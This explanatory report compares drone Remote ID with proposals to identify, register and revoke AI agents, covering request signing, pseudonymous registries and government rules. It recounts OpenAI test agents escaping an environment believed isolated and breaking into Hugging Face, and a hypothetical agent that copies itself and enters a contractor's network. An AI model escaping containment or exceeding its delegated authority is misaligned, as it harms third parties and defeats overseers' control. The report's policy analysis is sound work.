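The main practical advance is Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body) that lets agents sign their web requests. The company behind an agent registers a public key and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key. A website can then check the signature, whatever IP address the request comes from. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this a "passport for agents." According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, supports signed requests through its Signed agents program.

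Signatures defend well against ID spoofing, but they identify the company's platform, not the instance. A website can confirm from the signature that a request came from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, but not which session sent it or for whom. Companies have built something like the first half of the ID in Chan and colleagues' format. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that a signature doesn't even prove that an AI made the request, because an ordinary script can use the same credentials.

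*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) goes further and proposes standard headers that give the agent's name and version, the user it represents and what it intends to do. The user could remain anonymous, and a separate token would let the agent use that person's subscriptions without identifying them.

Few agents identify themselves reliably so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The review covered, among other things, the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies software to a website.

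| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Developer publishes stable user-agent strings and IP addresses for checking | 7 |
| Uses a string like the Chrome browser's and a home or local IP address | 6 |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |

ChatGPT Agent was the one that signed. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some may disclose more than their developers have documented. Amazon has already threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, did not identify itself.

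*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found a similar mixture in how AI systems collect web pages. It recorded ten user-agent strings that AI companies publicly acknowledge, but several systems also returned content fetched under a generic browser name.

Websites may be able to recognize some agents without the agents' cooperation. Wang and colleagues ran each of their seven agents through 1,000 trials and compared them with 56 students doing the same tasks. Some agents pasted in whole blocks of text or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on these behaviors and on technical details of the browser detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The researchers caution that future agents may imitate people more closely. Even when detection is correct, a website learns only which product is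 visiting, not who sent it.

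## Registering AI agents, and how far the drone model fits

An investigator can do little with a serial number or an agent ID until someone links it to a person. The FAA's registry makes that link for drones. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that AI agents need registration too, partly so that courts can deal with them. Anyone who sues has to know whom to name and where to deliver the papers. Companies register an address and someone who will accept legal documents, so a claimant doesn't have to find the shareholders. The United States has no such system for AI agents.

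### A registry that keeps names private

In August 2026, Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety held a workshop on infrastructure for agents. The 25 participants came from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the ID system they designed.

An agent first registers with an independent registry, which links it to its principal and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier," or PPID. The PPID shows a counterparty (whoever the agent is dealing with) that a person is legally responsible for the agent, without revealing who. In existing login standards, "pairwise" means each website gets a different identifier for the same user, so websites can't easily combine their records. If PPIDs work the same way, they would do for agents roughly what session IDs were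 supposed to do for drones.

The registry also holds an "agent profile" that lists the underlying model and its tests, the company that provides the agent, the principal, what the agent may do, and who approved it. Counterparties can choose to ignore identity, confirm only that a PPID exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through due process of law, after an agent has caused harm.

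Suppose an agent moves $40,000 out of a small company's bank account, and the company says it never approved the payment.

1. Some weeks earlier, the company's former bookkeeper registered the agent. The registry checked the bookkeeper's identity, issued a PPID, and recorded a profile stating that the company had authorized the agent to make payments.
2. The agent asks the bank for the transfer. For a small bill the bank might check only that the PPID exists. Because this sum is large, it also asks the registry what the agent may do. The profile shows an authorization, so the bank pays and stores the PPID with its record of the transfer.
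3. The company disputes the payment. The bank still has the PPID, but can't tell from it who registered the agent.
4. The company goes to court. A judge orders the registry to disclose the principal, and the registry names the bookkeeper.

Hadfield and colleagues compare the PPID to a license plate, which means little by itself but lets others trace a vehicle through a registry. The comparison is fair, but the trace is only as reliable as the registry's identity check. A careless registry would have given the judge an invented name. In this example, the registry had already accepted a false authorization, which is why the bank paid.

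Hadfield and colleagues say the system needs no new law or government body, because companies could start with existing protocols. This may be enough for a bank and a customer who have both agreed to use the registry. However, Hadfield pointed out in an earlier article that private systems can manage only the relationships among their members and the parties to a transaction, and that dealing with third parties would require public registration. The people who most need to trace an agent will often be third parties. A voluntary registry also cannot compel a bookkeeper to register.

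### The Hugging Face break-in

Hadfield and colleagues use an attack from July 2026 to show why attribution matters. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported its agents' role on July 21. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluator METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

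Investigators could connect these agents to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues worry that in the next case a malicious user might cover their tracks, or agents without a principal might run on poorly monitored servers. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, also considers the Hugging Face case easy, because OpenAI had built and launched the agents. Harder cases include an agent whose owner has died, one that belongs to an empty shell company, and a chain of sub-agents too long for anyone to follow.

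The break-in is a good argument for being able to trace agents, but a weaker one for PPIDs. A bank can require an identifier because it can refuse service to an agent that doesn't provide one. Hugging Face would have had no natural point at which to require one, since intruders don't request access. Registration could still have helped indirectly if the agents had needed to rent servers or pay for something else.

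### Two other ways to anchor an identity

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying each identity to a physical device. Many computers and security keys contain a chip with a secret key that nobody can copy out, so creating a thousand fake identities would take a thousand devices. Agents without such hardware could register at a lower level of trust. The registry would resemble the domain name system, with one body setting policy and competing companies handling registrations. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, and Drake was still revising it in October 2026.

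This design is in some ways the closest to a drone's serial number, because the identifier belongs to an object. But Drake writes that human operators are "accommodated but not required," so an agent could have a permanent, unforgeable identity and still have no one a victim could sue. The chip also identifies the machine, whose software can change.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out a particular AI as an actor with stable goals. In their opening story, a homeowner lets an agent improve the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models, and starts a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to the homeowner's door because something in the swarm used a defense contractor's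 network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both kinds of identity, since even careful owners can't foresee everything their agents do. They propose the "A-corp," a company that AIs run but identifiable humans own. Each official action would carry the company's digital certificate, which can be traced to the owners. They also expect principals to resist thin identity, because anyone who might be liable for an agent would prefer it to be hard to trace.

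Remote ID is relevant only to thin identity. No one fines the drone itself, so the FAA never had to decide what would deter it. Remote ID therefore does not help answer the separate question of whether the law should punish AI systems directly.

### What governments have done

No country appears to require AI agents in general to carry an ID. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed the rules in five jurisdictions in April 2026 and found no federal AI identity law in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper on the subject, without guidance on how to put it into practice. The government had launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February.

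The closest thing to an American registration law for AI agents is a bill, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on the same day that OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. It would create a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) registry of trusted agents and direct NIST to develop technical standards, according to Warner's office (2026). Biometric Update reported that, under an earlier draft, companies offering certain consumer agents would have to register before those agents could use the access to large platforms that the bill guarantees, and the FTC could let companies vouch for themselves. The bill is largely about competition and consumer protection, but an investigator could use a register of providers to find the company that supplied an agent and ask it about the user.

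In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents, which Srinivasan (2026) describes as the first from any government to target them specifically. The framework is guidance and doesn't require agents to be registered. China requires labels on AI-generated content and has registration systems for algorithms and chatbots. The European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats as a first step toward registering agents. These rules cover content, products and services, but they don't give each individual agent, such as one that contacts a bank, its own identifier.

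### Who cites drones as a precedent

No author, official or bill appears to have named Remote ID itself as a precedent for identifying AI agents. The closest serious proposal comes from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Her 2026 paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), describes a system with six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. She assembles it from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers, but the abstract doesn't single out Remote ID.

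*Registering the Machine*, an essay with no named author, discusses the FAA but uses the 2015 drone registry as its model rather than the broadcast rule. The essay presents the registry as proof that registration can be light for small risks and stricter for large ones. It also claims that when a drone crashes, the authorities can identify the operator. That claim is too strong, since none of the pilots in the FAA's recent penalty cases had registered.

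Other writers use different models, such as the company registers and securities-market identifiers that Werbach draws on in *Agents, Inc*. The comparison between Remote ID and agent IDs is therefore an analogy based on function, and the two systems need comparing part by part.

### What the identifier belongs to

A drone's serial number stays with one airframe, but Otsuka and colleagues describe four things an AI identifier could refer to: the trained model, the configured agent, a running process, or the authority a person has delegated. One configured agent can run as thousands of processes at once. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system that can follow agents as they copy and merge, whether they last "20 milliseconds or 20 years."

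Delegated authority is probably the most important of the four for tracing harm, because it leads to a person. The drone rule has a rough equivalent in the broadcast module, which a hobbyist can move between drones. Its serial number is better evidence of who owns the equipment than of which drone is in the air. But a module can be on only one drone at a time, while a principal or a thief could give the same credentials to a thousand agents. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying authority that passes through several agents in turn.

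A valid ID also reveals little about what an agent will do next. If hidden instructions on a web page hijack an agent, its ID still leads to the original principal, who may be another victim. The drone registry has a milder version of this problem when an owner lends out a drone.

### Finding the pilot or stopping the agent

Agents have no equivalent of the drone pilot's location, where an officer can go in person. An agent may run in a data center in Ireland for a user in Ohio, and visiting the data center would achieve little. A claimant needs an address for legal papers, which is slower to use than a pilot's location. Getting that address depends entirely on the registry, so the registry matters more for agents than for drones.

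But agent IDs could be used to stop an agent, whereas a Remote ID message doesn't give the police any means of grounding a drone. Hadfield suggests that if the law made counterparties check an agent's registration, revoking it would work as an "off-switch," because nobody could lawfully do business with the agent. How quickly this worked would depend on how often they checked. A bank that verified an agent in January and never checked again would keep serving it after a revocation in March. Hadfield raises the possibility of checking an AI model's registration every time a customer's software calls it, and agents might need something similar.

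An agent can do a lot of damage while the police wait for a name, so it would often be better to suspend the agent quickly and identify its principal later. Principals would need a quick way to appeal, since a mistaken suspension could stop a business from paying its staff.

### Who can see the identifier

Remote ID lets any bystander with a phone read a drone's signal, but an agent would show its ID only to the services it deals with. If an agent posted someone's photographs on a website, for example, that person would have to ask the website for the agent's ID, which the website might not have kept.

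This seems a reasonable tradeoff for privacy, because a public feed of agents' activities would reveal far more about people than a record of drone flights. Under the drone rule, what people can see depends on who they are, while in Hadfield and colleagues' system it depends mostly on what the agent is trying to do, until a court becomes involved.

Querying a registry over the internet resembles the network system that the FAA proposed in 2019 and then dropped. Some of the old objections no longer apply, because agents are online anyway and don't need extra data plans. But an attack on the registry could still hold up every transaction that depends on it, and the registry's operator could still use the queries to track whom each agent deals with. Signed credentials that a bank can check without contacting the registry would reduce both problems, but the bank might then miss a recent revocation.

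### Who does the work

Deployers such as OpenAI or Anthropic could issue IDs automatically to the agents they host, as manufacturers do for drones. Most of their users would hardly notice.

Home-built agents leave a bigger gap in registration than home-built drones do. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers with whatever model they like. *Registering the Machine* reports that in February 2026 researchers found more than 40,000 copies exposed to the public internet. The FAA can require the builder of a homemade drone to buy a Remote ID module or fly in a FRIA. Someone running OpenClaw could in principle register it for a PPID, but so far no rule requires them to.

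Agent proposals have an advantage over the FAA's rule, which gave nobody the job of receiving drones' broadcasts. Websites and banks already receive agents' requests. Hadfield would give such counterparties a legal duty to check that an agent is registered. She compares a similar duty for buyers of AI models to the one on employers, who face penalties if they don't check that a worker may legally work.

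This does turn private companies into enforcers. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, criticizes a version of the idea that would make companies that sell computing power or process payments liable for dealing with unregistered agents. The title refers to a federal program of the 2010s that critics accused of pressing banks to drop lawful but disfavored businesses. The worry is reasonable, because a payment company that faces heavy liability for accepting an unregistered agent and loses little by refusing a registered one will refuse too many registered agents.

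### Exemptions

The FAA's main exemption is easy to apply because anyone can weigh a drone to see whether it is over the limit. There is no comparable measurement for agents. *Registering the Machine* suggests requiring registration for agents that can, for example, run code, use external systems, make transactions, or operate alone for more than 24 hours. Most useful agents can already do at least one of these, so few of them would be exempt. An agent's abilities also change whenever its user connects a new tool.

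Hadfield and colleagues would instead set requirements by activity. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and agents might likewise need it to open accounts, rent AI chips or synthesize biological materials. This is more practical because the service provider knows what the agent is asking for, even if it knows nothing about how the agent works. But users could split a large transfer among many agents to stay below the limit. Banks already look for people who split transfers, but to catch those who use agents, they would need to link the agents to a common principal. Pairwise identifiers could make the agents harder to link if each agent had its own.

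The AI equivalent of a FRIA would be a closed test environment where developers could run agents without IDs. Its boundaries would be harder to check than a FRIA's, which can be seen on a map. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. A testing exemption should therefore require evidence that the containment works. Perhaps agents should carry IDs even during tests, as drones with Remote ID must do inside a FRIA.

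### Agents that don't identify themselves

Rajagopalan, whom Pearson quotes, draws on the law of the sea to answer the objection that criminals won't register their agents. A ship without a nationality invites enforcement for that reason alone. She would treat an unregistered agent as a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful," which any compliant provider could refuse to serve. Some criminals would still get through, but each provider that joined would make it harder to operate without an ID.

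This reply is stronger for agents than for drones in one respect. A drone that doesn't broadcast can still fly, so somebody has to notice it and send an officer. A bank can keep an agent from getting money by refusing its instructions, without police or a receiver network.

Pearson points out that an agent could get around a refusal by using providers that ignore the rules, running on privately owned hardware, presenting stolen credentials, or paying a person to open an account for it. Pearson concludes that the system would mostly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with." The FAA's point about careless pilots may also apply to agents, since an honest user's badly supervised agent can cause harm, and a registry would help the victims find that user.

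A more basic difficulty is that an agent without an ID can look like an ordinary customer, whereas a drone is recognizable even without one. A website can't refuse unidentified agents unless it can tell them from people. The kind of behavioral detection Wang and colleagues tested may not work for long. Demanding proof from everyone would burden human users, as Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge.

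The reply therefore works best where people also have to identify themselves. An agent that poses as a human to open a bank account still needs a human's identity documents, so posing gains it little unless it can steal or borrow them. The reply works much less well for email, forums and ordinary web browsing, where people expect to remain anonymous. A missing ID is also not yet a good reason to investigate, because so few agents sign their requests that an investigator who followed up every unsigned one would spend most of the time on legitimate users.
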